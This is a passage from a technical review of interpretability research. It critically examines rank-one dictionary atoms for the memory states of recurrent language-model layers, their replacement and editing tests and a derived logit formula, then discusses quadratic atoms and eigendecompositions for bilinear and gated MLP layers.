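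Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

α shrinks the memory and β scales the correction. Suppose the memory, after shrinking, returns r for the key kₜ. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) notes that the layer normalizes its keys, so we can take kₜ to have length one. The first term then reduces r to (1 − β)r, and the second adds βv. If β is 0.8, the old value r is 10 and the new value v is 20, the memory now returns 18. Because the erasure and the write use the same key, they combine into a single outer product, βkₜ(v − r)ᵀ.

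Mamba-2 doesn't erase anything selectively. It only shrinks the memory and adds to it:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ.

RWKV-7, a third recurrent design, erases under one key and writes under another. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, give an update that becomes, in the present order,

Sₜ = diag(wₜ)Sₜ₋₁ − (aₜ ⊙ κₜ)κₜᵀSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ.

Here wₜ holds a separate decay rate for each entry of the key, κₜ is the removal key, and aₜ sets how much to remove. The removed and added matrices each have rank one, but their key vectors generally differ, so together they have rank two.

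Young accordingly treats RWKV-7 as a rank-two case and Mamba-2 as a diagonal one. The diagonal label appears to be wrong, because Yang and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SinkState*, all write Mamba-2's addition as an outer product. Jiang, Li and colleagues also point out that the later designs changed how the memory forgets but kept the rank-one write. The dimensions Young lists for the Mamba-2 memory, 128×64, also match the outer product of a 128-entry key and a 64-entry value. All three layers therefore add a rank-one matrix at each token, and Young did not test a layer that writes anything else.

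### What the dictionary learns

Each recurrent layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism with separate memories. Young trained one dictionary per head, mostly on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each dictionary had 2,048 atoms, of which 32 could be active at once. Young trained it on about five million memory matrices that the model produced while processing web text.

Atom i is the outer product wᵢuᵢᵀ of a key vector wᵢ and a value vector uᵢ, each with 128 entries. Such atoms make the decoder much smaller, but the dictionary's total size depends just as much on the encoder. A flat SAE for these memories has about 67 million parameters. Rank-one atoms with an ordinary encoder reduce that to 34 million, and using a bilinear encoder as well reduces it to 1.1 million.

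Training fits these atoms to the whole memory Sₜ, in which later updates have changed the earlier writes. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) expands such a memory into a sum over all earlier tokens, where each term is one token's write after every later update has transformed it. The memory keeps no separate entry for any token. In Gated DeltaNet, a write βkvᵀ turns into β(Pk)vᵀ, where P is the product of the matrices α(I − βkkᵀ) from the later tokens. The write keeps its rank of one and its value vector, but its key vector changes. An atom could therefore fit the memory well and still have the wrong key for replacing a fresh write. A sum of outer products also doesn't determine its terms, so minimizing reconstruction error doesn't particularly favor atoms that match individual writes.

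### How much the rank-one shape costs

Young compared five dictionaries on three layers of the 0.8B model. The table gives the squared reconstruction error in units of 10⁻⁵, averaged over 16 heads and three random seeds. Its first row instead gives the ratio of the memory's largest singular value to its second largest, which measures how much a single outer product dominates the memory.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 17 |
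|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of singular values | 12 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Flat atoms, ordinary encoder | 2.61 | 2.58 | 30.1 |
| Rank-one atoms, ordinary encoder | 2.83 | 2.69 | 52.8 |
| Flat atoms, bilinear encoder | 3.93 | 3.35 | 39.0 |
| Rank-one atoms, bilinear encoder | 4.07 | 3.09 | 54.0 |
| Rank-one atoms, same vectors in encoder and decoder | 7.63 | 5.98 | 80.5 |

With an ordinary encoder, rank-one atoms raise the reconstruction error by 8% over the flat dictionary in layer 1 and by 4% in layer 9, a small increase given that they have one sixty-fourth of the parameters. In layer 17, where the memory is less concentrated, they raise it by 75%. Combining rank-one atoms with a bilinear encoder raises the error in layer 1 by 56%, so Young's summary that rank-one reconstruction stays within 8% of the flat dictionary in layers 1 and 9 holds only for the ordinary encoder.

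The bilinear encoder's main advantage is its lower share of inactive atoms (32% against 80% in a flat dictionary), but this depends on the amount of training. When Young trained on half a million memory matrices per head for 20 epochs, 93% of the atoms were inactive under the bilinear encoder and 87% in the flat dictionary. With ten times the data and 200 epochs, the bilinear encoder again had the lower share, 86% against 93%. In the head that supplied most of the detailed results (head 4 of layer 9), 1,732 of the 2,048 atoms were inactive, or 85%, so the 32% figure describes that dictionary poorly.

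Rank-two atoms barely improved on rank-one atoms. They lowered the mean reconstruction error in layer 9 by 3%, and their median KL divergence over 24,600 positions was about 3% lower. But when Young replaced the memories of all heads with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was 20.360 with rank-two atoms and 20.347 with rank-one atoms. One would expect this of a layer that adds one outer product per token, and it is some evidence that rank one is sufficient for these atoms. Testing whether the rank-one constraint is necessary requires a comparison with flat atoms.

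### The replacement test

Young's replacement test, described earlier, compares replacing a write with the most active atom at that position, deleting the write, and replacing it with a random rank-one matrix. The atom gave a lower KL divergence than deletion at 4,481 of 4,851 positions (92.4%) in layers 1, 9 and 17. The median divergences for the atom, deletion and the random matrix were in the ratio 1 : 2.70 : 4.90. The result held across heads in layer 9, where fifteen of the sixteen had active atoms to test and their rates ranged from 83% to 93%. A few very active atoms do not account for the result, since the average rate over 87 separate atoms was 89.8%. The atom did worse than deletion more often where the write mattered less, at 12.3% of positions in the quarter with the smallest deletion effects and 4.9% in the quarter with the largest.

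The inserted atoms were still far from equivalent to the writes they replaced. In head 4 of layer 9, the median divergence was 0.41 with the atom and 1.09 with deletion. The learned atom changed the model's most likely next token at 40–42% of positions, and deletion changed it at 63–70%, depending on the kind of atom. For the three atoms that Young examines most closely, the median divergence was close to that for deletion, although random matrices raised the divergence four- to fivefold.

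### How strong a baseline is deletion?

In Young's test, deleting the write removes βkvᵀ, but the layer still erases the old value under the same key, so the memory is not what it would be if the layer had skipped the token. In the example above, the memory would return 10 with no update, 18 with the full update and 2 after deletion, so deletion leaves it further from 18 than skipping the update would. Anything that puts back a value similar to the old one may therefore beat deletion, even if it doesn't represent the new write.

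Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, raise the more general objection that removing a component puts a model into a state it does not otherwise produce. In their experiments on recurrent language models, they replace an activation with one the same model produced for a matched prompt. The equivalent here would be to insert the write from another token. That write would have a natural size and direction but the wrong content, so a learned atom would have to do better than it to show that the atom carries the right content.

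A random rank-one matrix cannot serve this purpose because real writes are not random. Jiang and colleagues split the memory of Qwen3.5-9B and a Mamba-2 model into its singular components just before each write. The largest component alone captured 18–65% of the squared length of the incoming key or value, while a random direction would capture about 1%. If a component captures a share p of the key and a share p′ of the value, the cosine between its outer product and the write is √(pp′), apart from the sign. The cosine would be 0.18 if both shares were at the bottom of that range and 0.65 if both were at the top. Inserting the memory's largest component would therefore put back something similar to the missing write without any dictionary.

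Young sorts the main dictionary's 316 active atoms into two groups by their median cosine with the native write. The 222 atoms above 0.05, which Young calls registers, have a median of 0.262, and the other 94, called bundles, have a median of 0.009. So even the registers are typically no closer to the write than the memory's own largest component might be, though the two measurements come from models of different sizes.

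These cosines also rule out the simplest explanation of the test result, that the atom succeeds because it approximates the write. Let the native write have length one, and let an atom with cosine c to it be inserted at length s. The squared distance between them is

1 − 2sc + s²,

whereas deletion is at a distance of 1. The atom is closer than deletion only if s < 2c. At c = 0.262, an atom inserted at the full length of the write has a squared distance of 1.48, so it is a worse approximation than nothing at all. If c is negative, the atom is a worse approximation at any length. Yet the 26 atoms with a negative median cosine beat deletion at 91.5% of positions, almost the same rate as the 18 atoms with the highest cosines (92.7%).

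| Median cosine with the native write | Atoms | Positions | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 26 | 481 | 91.5% |
| 0 to 0.05 | 68 | 1,069 | 88.0% |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 10 | 122 | 81.1% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 33 | 480 | 92.9% |
| 0.30 or more | 18 | 274 | 92.7% |

Across atoms, the correlation between cosine and win rate was 0.19, which was not statistically significant, and on Mamba-2 it was 0.008. An atom that points away from the write and still repairs most of the damage must do something other than supply the missing write. It may restore part of what the layer erased, or match the write only in the few directions that later queries read. Young's experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

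The erasure cannot fully explain why learned atoms beat deletion. Mamba-2 has no selective erasure, so deleting its write leaves the same memory as skipping it, yet learned atoms still beat deletion there at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. The median divergence was 1.62 after deletion, 0.97 with a learned atom, and 2.32 with a random matrix.

### The control with a flat dictionary

Young's most informative control tests whether the dictionary needs rank-one atoms. Young trains an ordinary flat SAE on the same memories, uses it to reconstruct the memory at a given position, and keeps only the largest singular component of the reconstruction. This component is an outer product, so it can replace the native write. Young scales it to the native write's length before inserting it, and scales the matched dictionary's atoms the same way for this comparison.

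| Layer | Positions | Matched dictionary beats deletion | Flat SAE cut to rank one beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet (Qwen3.5-0.8B) | 1,851 | 91.25% | 91.36% |
| RWKV-7 (1.5B) | 6,591 | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| Mamba-2 (370M) | 2,367 | 82.85% | 76.30% |

On Gated DeltaNet, the two methods differ by two positions out of 1,851. Young attributes this to a single outer product dominating the memory, which leads both methods to the same direction. That is plausible, since the first singular value in layer 9 is 6.8 times the second, and Jiang and colleagues found similar concentration in larger models. But it weakens the case for the matched dictionary where its results are best. If the memory's dominant direction is enough to pass the test, passing it does not show that the dictionary has isolated a feature. An even simpler control would use the memory's largest singular component,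 without an SAE.

The dominant direction may also carry little meaning. Jiang and colleagues ran three recurrent models on books and on random sequences of tokens. A single direction captured 39–74% of the squared length of all queries, keys or values in most cases on the books, and 72–90% on the random tokens. Since the direction is more dominant when the text is meaningless, it probably reflects how the layer works in general, much like the massive activations that Delisle and Tan found in other models.

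Both methods did worse than deletion on RWKV-7, and the gap, measured over more than 6,000 positions, is too large to be chance. This contradicts Young's conclusion, which lists RWKV-7 among the architectures where learned atoms beat deletion.

Only Mamba-2 favours the matched dictionary, by 6.55 percentage points. The gap is well outside sampling error if the positions are independent, but it comes from one head and one training run. Young describes the atoms inconsistently, as diagonal in the text and as rank one in the list of training settings. If they were rank one, they matched the layer's actual write, and the result is the study's best evidence that the shape helps. Diagonal atoms would not have matched it, so something else would have to explain the lead. Young also reports a higher rate of 88.1% for Mamba-2, but it comes from a later, larger sample of atoms with no reported flat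 control, so it cannot be used to calculate the matched dictionary's lead.

### Where the atoms fail

Young takes the chance-level result on the model with 4 billion parameters as a sign that, in larger models, rebuilding the memory well does not ensure that the atoms match the writes, and proposes training on the writes directly. The result comes from one head in one layer, which is weak evidence for a trend with model size. Young also states in an appendix that the rate stays above 89% across the Qwen models up to 27 billion parameters, but the table cited there contains only cosines and counts of atoms, and the 4B result contradicts the claim.

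Rank-one atoms fail in DeltaNet, an older design with the same erasure but no overall decay α. In one head of a 1.3B model, Young found six register atoms with a median cosine of 0.997 to the native write, yet atoms beat deletion at only 48.3% of 395 positions in that head. Without decay, the memory accumulates everything the layer has written, and one singular component accounts for 98% of its variance. Young argues that the atoms there match the average write over the whole text instead of the write at the tested position.

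The test may also have had little to measure in that head, where deleting the write caused a median divergence of only 0.00023, thousands of times smaller than in Gated DeltaNet. Still, DeltaNet has atoms that resemble the writes but fail the test, while Qwen3.5-0.8B has atoms that pass it without resembling the writes. Resembling the native write and passing the replacement test are evidently different properties, and giving atoms the same shape as the write guarantees neither.

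### The logit formula

Young also derives a formula for how a rank-one change in the memory affects a token's logit, the score the model gives the token before converting all scores to probabilities. The derivation has five steps.

1. Add a small matrix εwuᵀ to the memory at token t₀. On a fixed text, the layer's later keys, values and gates stay the same, because they come from the layers below. The later writes are thus identical with and without the edit and cancel when we take the difference.
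2. Each later update multiplies the difference by α(I − βkkᵀ). This turns w into α(w − β(k·w)k) and leaves u alone. If the later keys are nearly perpendicular to w, only the factor α matters, and after several tokens the difference is εGwuᵀ, where G is the product of all the α.
3. A query q at token t reads εG(w·q)u from this difference.
4. The rest of the network converts the reading into a change of the final activation. To first order, this is multiplication by a matrix J of derivatives. The logit therefore changes by εG(w·q)⟨Ju, e⟩, where e is the output vector of the token in question.
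5. Young replaces Ju with u and lets G absorb the difference. For an edit of size one, this gives

Δlogit ≈ G · (w·q) · ⟨u, e⟩.

The three factors measure how much of the edit survives, how well the query matches the edit's key, and how strongly the edit's value favours the token. The first three steps are sound, and the difference stays rank one even if the keys overlap with w, because the erasure changes only the key vector.

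Step 5 relies on a much stronger assumption. According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5 apply a normalization, an output gate and a linear projection after they read the memory. J includes these operations and all later layers. The product ⟨u, e⟩ is undefined without the projection, because u has 128 entries and e has as many as the model's main activation. Young includes the projection when using the formula to choose an edit.

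The median R² (the share of variance in the measured changes that the formula explains) was 0.98 over 50 atoms, four sizes of edit and 500 prompts. But according to the appendix, Young fitted G by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, atom and evaluated token. Only the size of the edit varies within a combination, so the fit tests little more than whether doubling the edit doubles its effect. If G is instead the same for every token, as another passage has it, its fitted value still depends on the prompt and the atom, as does w·q, so G would compensate for an error in w·q. The formula also fit well only for the tokens that the edit affected most. At the fiftieth-ranked token, R² was about 0.05.

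The results differ in a test without fitted numbers. For 2,000 combinations of prompt, position and target token, Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise the token's logit and wrote it into the memory at one position. The logit rose in 84.6% of cases, and the typical size of the change was about right, with a median ratio of measured to predicted change of 1.08. Across individual edits, however, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of only 0.162. Young's main text gives the pooled R² as 0.06, but the appendix gives it as −0.06. Only the negative value is possible, because R² cannot exceed the squared correlation, which is 0.026. A negative R² means that the formula predicted the changes less accurately than their average would have.

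The formula also had a negative R² on Mamba-2 (−0.07) and on the 4B Qwen model (−0.05). The replacement of Ju with u, which ignores everything between the memory and the prediction, is a more likely cause than G. Young attributes the result to G because other architectures lack the same gate, but Mamba-2 multiplies its memory by a single factor α at each token and has no erasure, so step 2 holds there exactly, and the larger Qwen model uses the same update as the small one. The formula is best treated as a good guide to the sign of an effect in one head, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

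### Editing the memory

If atoms are faithful, one should be able to change the model's behaviour through them. In the most striking demonstration, Young made an edit at three consecutive positions, each at three times the length of the native write. The model initially ranked the target tokens between 100th and 1,000th. The target token appeared in 33.3% of the 20-token continuations without the edit and in all 300 with it. The design implies that these 300 trials came from 30 prompts, so they are not independent. Tokens with an initial rank of about 10,000 or worse never appeared, and doubling the strength of the edit reduced its success.

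This edit's value vector comes from applying the logit formula to the model's own weights, without any learned atom, so the edit does not test the dictionary. It does show that a rank-one matrix in the layer's memory can control the output. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

The experiments that do involve atoms had smaller effects. One atom seemed to promote the token "space". Deleting the write at 150 positions where this atom was active lowered the token's log-probability by a median of 0.116, a drop of about 11% in its probability. The token's median rank fell from 68,485th to 77,444th, so it was already a very unlikely prediction before the deletion. Adding the atom at 150 positions where it was not active had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

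On the 4B model, Young amplified atoms in layer 9 that were more active at the ends of sentences. The average number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2 at five times the usual activation and to 13.4 at ten times. Amplifying random atoms tenfold gave 19.0. Young chose the fivefold level after seeing the results, but the effect survived a correction for this. The experiment does not explain why amplifying sentence-boundary atoms reduced line breaks, when one might expect an increase. A similar attempt with proper-noun atoms in layer 12 failed; 8.6% of words were capitalized before the edit and 8.5% after.

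### Later work on recurrent memory

None of the more recent studies of recurrent memory repeats Young's experiments, but several offer evidence about what a feature of the memory should look like. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines small models that learned to recall values for given keys. Projecting both sides of their memory matrices onto the vocabulary reveals a table of the stored key-value pairs, though the raw matrices look meaningless. At least in this artificial task, the two-sided form of the memory is the right one for reading it. One could project the key and value vectors of a rank-one atom in the same way, but would first have to split a flat atom into outer products.

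Another approach uses no learned atoms. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a method that assigns credit for a model's output to its input tokens. It passes contributions backwards from the reading of a Gated DeltaNet memory through every earlier update, separately for the key, the value and both gates. It therefore follows the actual writes, including the erasure that Young's deletion test leaves in place.

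Researchers disagree about whether models use the memory as a store of separate associations. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) studies models that, like Qwen3.5, combine recurrent layers with attention. After the model had processed a context, the experimenters kept either the attention layers' record of it or the recurrent memory, and reset the other. They conclude that the recurrent memory does not work as an addressable store for retrieving facts.

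Kale and colleagues changed the memory more selectively and found that some models do retrieve from it. Their prompts stated, for example, that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. Writing a different fact into the recurrent layers after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect depended on the key (Alice), not the fact's position in the prompt, as expected if the layer looks up values by key. But three of the seven models tested showed no such effect, and neither their architecture nor their training explained the difference.

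## Do quadratic atoms suit gated and bilinear layers?

A recurrent layer writes new outer products at every token, so researchers can only learn a dictionary for it from data. A bilinear layer's outer products are in its weights, so researchers can write down everything the layer computes without running it. Quadratic atoms match a bilinear layer exactly. Most current language models use gated layers, which quadratic forms only approximate. The quadratic dictionaries researchers have trained on these models reconstruct activations without accounting for how a layer uses them.

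### The layer as a three-way array

Each hidden neuron of a bilinear layer multiplies two projections of the input x. The layer adds up these products, each along its neuron's output direction pₐ:

y = Σₐ pₐ (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x).

Entry o of the output is therefore a quadratic form xᵀBₒx, with one matrix per output:

Bₒ = Σₐ pₒₐ wₐvₐᵀ.

Stacking these matrices gives a three-way array with entries Σₐ pₒₐ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ. This has the form of a CP decomposition in which each hidden neuron contributes one outer product of three vectors. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 neurons, the array is 512×512×512 and is the sum of 2,048 outer products.

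The layer's behaviour does not determine the whole array, because each matrix has the same x on both sides. The three matrices

```
0 1     0 0     0  ½
0 0     1 0     ½  0
```

all compute x₁x₂. In general, only the symmetric part ½(B + Bᵀ) affects the output. A neuron's share of it is ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ), which has rank two unless w and v are parallel.

### Are the hidden neurons unique?

*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) studies whether a different set of neurons could compute the same function, in networks whose neurons raise a single projection to a power. It proves that a two-layer network of this kind is unique exactly when a partially symmetric CP decomposition is unique. The answer below for neurons that multiply two different projections is an inference from the general theorems, not a published result.

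A symmetrized neuron is an output vector times a rank-two matrix, so the relevant theory is that of block-term decompositions. By the theorem of Koiran and Oliveira, the blocks are unique if all the input vectors wₐ and vₐ together are linearly independent and no two output directions are parallel. Splitting a block into squares is ambiguous, since

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = ¼(2x₁ + ½x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − ½x₂)².

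But a quadratic form of rank two factors into a product of two linear terms in at most one way, up to order and scale. So under these conditions, the function determines both vectors of every neuron, because the layer's form rules out the alternative splits.

The number of neurons is the difficulty, because the independence condition allows at most 256 neurons with 512 inputs. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* gives conditions for essential uniqueness of many blocks, but they have the same limit. If each neuron squares a single projection (w = v), the blocks have rank one, and Domanov and De Lathauwer's results for arrays with symmetric slices apply.

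| Neurons in a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs | Number |
|---|---|
| Products, with all input vectors independent | 256 |
| Squares, generic uniqueness from Kruskal's condition | 767 |
| Squares, generic uniqueness from Domanov and De Lathauwer | 991 |
| A typical layer of this width | 2,048 |

The proofs stop at these limits, but uniqueness may hold well beyond them. The symmetric array has about 67 million independent entries and the 2,048 neurons have only 3.1 million free numbers, which makes uniqueness plausible but doesn't prove it. One can avoid the question by comparing arrays instead of neurons, as *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) does for networks built from bilinear layers.

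Even a proof of uniqueness would be of limited use for interpretability, because the unique shortest decomposition would consist of the layer's own neurons. Anyone with the weights already has these, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. More interpretable atoms would have to come from a longer decomposition, which these theorems do not cover, or from a different constraint.

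### One eigendecomposition per output

In 2024, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used perpendicularity as the constraint. Their method has three steps.

1. Choose an output direction u that already has a meaning, such as the direction that raises the score of one digit in an image classifier.
2. Add up the symmetric matrices Bₒ with weights uₒ. The result is a single symmetric matrix Q, and xᵀQx is the layer's output along u.
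3. Compute the eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of Q. The output along u is then exactly Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)².

Each term depends on only one projection, so the eigenvectors don't interact. In classifiers trained on MNIST handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that keeping only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors per digit reduced a model's accuracy by less than 1%.

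Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They trained a classifier to say whether an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. Squaring a projection suits this task unusually well, because an image and its negative should count alike. For a causal test, they built masks from another classifier's eigenvectors and added them to images. The masks lowered accuracy more than randomly permuted versions did, so the eigenvectors predicted the effect of an intervention. However, the intervention changed only the input, and the model was very small.

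### The negation circuit

For language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from flat SAEs. They trained a six-layer, 33-million-parameter transformer with bilinear layers on simple children's stories, then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of those layers. One output atom in layer 4 was active on words such as "not" and "never" and promoted positive words such as "good". Another promoted negative words and pointed in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.975 between the two.

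The weights show how the layer computes the first of these atoms. Input atoms for negation interact strongly with input atoms for negative sentiment, but neither kind interacts much with itself. The layer therefore promotes a positive word only when both negation and negative sentiment are present, much like a logical AND.

The matrix Q for this atom has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Because they have opposite signs, the two terms 0.62(e₁·x)² − 0.66(e₂·x)² factor into a single product (a·x)(b·x). Because they are nearly equal in size, a and b are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.03. The eigendecomposition gives a difference of two squares, but these terms are more naturally described as one product of two projections, which is the same operation a hidden neuron performs.

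The two eigenvectors predicted the atom's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the atom was active. Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit by hand and report correlations for it but no interventions. Results were similar in a broader sample across three models with up to 335 million parameters. On tokens where an output atom was active, a single eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most atoms.

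In the biggest model, training an SAE 16 times longer raised the mean correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the normalized reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. With longer training, flat atoms therefore came to resemble simple quadratic functions of the layer's input, although nothing in their training required it. This is good evidence that low-rank quadratic forms describe bilinear layers well, but it also shows that a flat dictionary can find outputs with this structure.

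### The cost of perpendicular eigenvectors

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, and a network's features need not be. Suppose that an output responds to two directions 45 degrees apart, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.71, 0.71), with equal strength:

```
u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ =  1.5  0.5
                 0.5  0.5
```

The eigenvectors of this matrix point at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees, with eigenvalues of 1.71 and 0.29. The leading eigenvector lies halfway between the true directions, and the other is 67.5 degrees from the nearer one. The decomposition computes the output exactly, but neither eigenvector matches a true direction.

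Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expected that forcing eigenvectors to be perpendicular could split one feature among several of them. They also found eigenvectors that combined different meanings. In a small language model, the leading positive eigenvector for the output "swim" was active both after "love to" and in sentences about putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit". Squaring makes such mixtures more likely because inputs at opposite ends of an eigenvector have the same effect.

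The problem arises partly because the method computes a separate eigendecomposition for each output. If several outputs use u₁ and u₂ in different proportions, their matrices together can identify both directions, as in Jennrich's algorithm. Pearce and colleagues suggest learning a sparse dictionary for the array itself, which would not require the atoms to be perpendicular.

### How far a gated layer is from a bilinear one

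*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that bilinear MLPs build their algebraic form into the model. An analyst who wants exact quadratic atoms therefore has to choose a bilinear architecture before training. This seems to reduce performance only slightly. In a comparison by Pearce and colleagues on the children's stories, a bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated layer common in open models, after the same number of passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse in some settings, and proposes another gate that keeps their weight structure.

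Existing gated models can also be converted to bilinear ones. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from the gates of TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy that received the same training but kept the nonlinearity, and the gap was still shrinking. An analysis of the converted model is exact for that model, but it need not hold for the original.

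Gated and bilinear layers differ most when the input changes sign. SwiGLU applies σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to one of its two projections, here v·x, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and sets large negative ones almost to zero. Take a neuron with w·x = 1 and v·x = 5. The bilinear version gives 5 for both x and −x, because both projections change sign. The gated version gives 4.97 for x and 0.03 for −x. Adding more atoms to a quadratic form without linear terms cannot reproduce this difference, because any such form gives the same value for x and −x.

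### Reconstructing xxᵀ

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the quadratic form in the dictionary instead of the network, which makes it applicable to any model. Each atom is a matrix Wᵢ, and its coefficient for an activation x is

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx.

The autoencoder reconstructs X = xxᵀ, the matrix of products of all pairs of entries of x, rather than x itself. Its reconstruction is X̂ = Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ. Each coefficient zᵢ is a weighted sum of the entries of X, so the autoencoder is linear in X, and one can compare or combine atoms using their weights alone.

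For an activation with 1,024 entries, X has 524,800 distinct entries. In the newer work by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, the dictionary has 8,192 atoms, too few to copy every possible X. A flat dictionary with more atoms than dimensions could copy its input without sparsity, but this one has to select what to keep. Training never has to construct the large matrices, because the squared error is

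‖X̂ − X‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴,

where Kᵢⱼ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of Wᵢ and Wⱼ. For atoms of the form lᵢrᵢᵀ, this is simply (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ).

A penalty encourages each atom to respond strongly to few tokens, but it does not set coefficients to zero. When Dooms and Gauderis tried a TopK rule, they needed more than 500 active atoms per token for competitive reconstruction. The uniqueness theorem for sparse codes assumes exact zeros, so it does not cover these dictionaries.

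### Atomic, composite and quadratic priors

Dooms and colleagues compare three priors, their term for restrictions on the atoms. An atom's receptive field is the set of activations for which its coefficient exceeds a threshold.

| Dictionary | Atom | Boundary of the receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE | direction w | one plane |
| Atomic | wwᵀ | two parallel planes, one on each side of the origin |
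| Composite | weighted sum of a few matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ | ellipsoid or hyperboloid in a few dimensions |
| Quadratic | any symmetric matrix | any quadratic surface centred on the origin |

The composite version builds each atom as a weighted sum of rank-one matrices from a shared set of 16,384. Only 0.1% of the possible weights may be nonzero, an average of about 16 per atom. Positive weights give an ellipsoid, and weights of mixed sign give a hyperboloid. Dooms and colleagues describe the sum of two squares as a detector for both directions together, but a strong input along one direction is enough to pass the threshold. A product like the one in the negation circuit, which is a difference of squares, does require both directions.

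The atomic prior has a more basic difficulty. If an activation is the sum of two features, x = w₁ + w₂, then

xxᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + (w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ),

and atoms for the two separate features cannot supply the bracket. More generally, a sum of r atoms wᵢwᵢᵀ with independent directions has rank r, while xxᵀ has rank one. Atoms with independent directions can therefore reconstruct an activation exactly only if a single atom is active and x is parallel to it. An activation made of 32 flat features has 32 squares and 496 cross terms, which may be why the TopK version needed over 500 atoms. If the superposition hypothesis is right, sparse sums of directions do not become sparse sums of squares.

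The atomic dictionaries trained in practice are less restricted than the definition. According to the published pseudocode, each atom has two separate vectors, l and r, so its symmetric part can have rank two, like that of a bilinear neuron. An atom can therefore represent a product and supply a cross term.

### Reconstruction and rank on Qwen3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained all three versions on every second layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The quadratic version reconstructed xxᵀ best, followed by the composite version and then the atomic version. The order was the same on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. They conclude that activations contain multi-dimensional structure that single directions don't capture.

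The order alone is weak evidence for this. With the same 8,192 atoms, every atomic dictionary is also a composite one with a single nonzero weight per atom, and every composite dictionary is also a quadratic one, so the larger class can always fit at least as well if training succeeds. A more informative result comes from the 2025 paper, in which Dooms and Gauderis mixed 16,384 rank-one atoms into only 2,048 combinations. This narrower dictionary still reconstructed better than the unmixed atoms in all but the first layers. However, it had about twice as many parameters, so part of the gain may come from size.

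The comparison with flat SAEs needs a correction, because a flat SAE reconstructs x and not xxᵀ. If x and x̂ both have length one and their squared distance is s, then

‖xxᵀ − x̂x̂ᵀ‖² = 2s − ½s²,

so the error roughly doubles for small s. After an exact version of this correction, the bilinear autoencoders had a lower error than a TopK SAE in most layers. But the SAE had only 32 active atoms and did not train on xxᵀ, while the bilinear autoencoders could use all of their atoms at once. The result therefore does not show that quadratic atoms reconstruct better at equal sparsity.

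The ranks of the atoms depend heavily on the prior. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite atoms well, whereas most quadratic atoms had full rank. Dooms and colleagues infer that low rank emerges only when training requires it. The 0.1% limit explains some of the concentration in composite atoms, but probably not all, since an average of 16 weights allows more than five dimensions. By contrast, in the bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues studied, two eigenvectors predicted most output atoms well even though no one restricted the rank of the weights.

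### Are quadratic atoms more selective?

Dooms and colleagues also argue that quadratic atoms are active far more rarely than flat ones. They take a random activation x and a direction w, both of length one, and compare the probability that (w·x)² exceeds a threshold τ with the probability that w·x does. By their theorem, the ratio of the first probability to the second shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions d, in proportion to exp(−dτ(1 − τ)/2). For τ = 0.5 and 1,024 dimensions, they give a ratio of about 10⁻⁵⁶.

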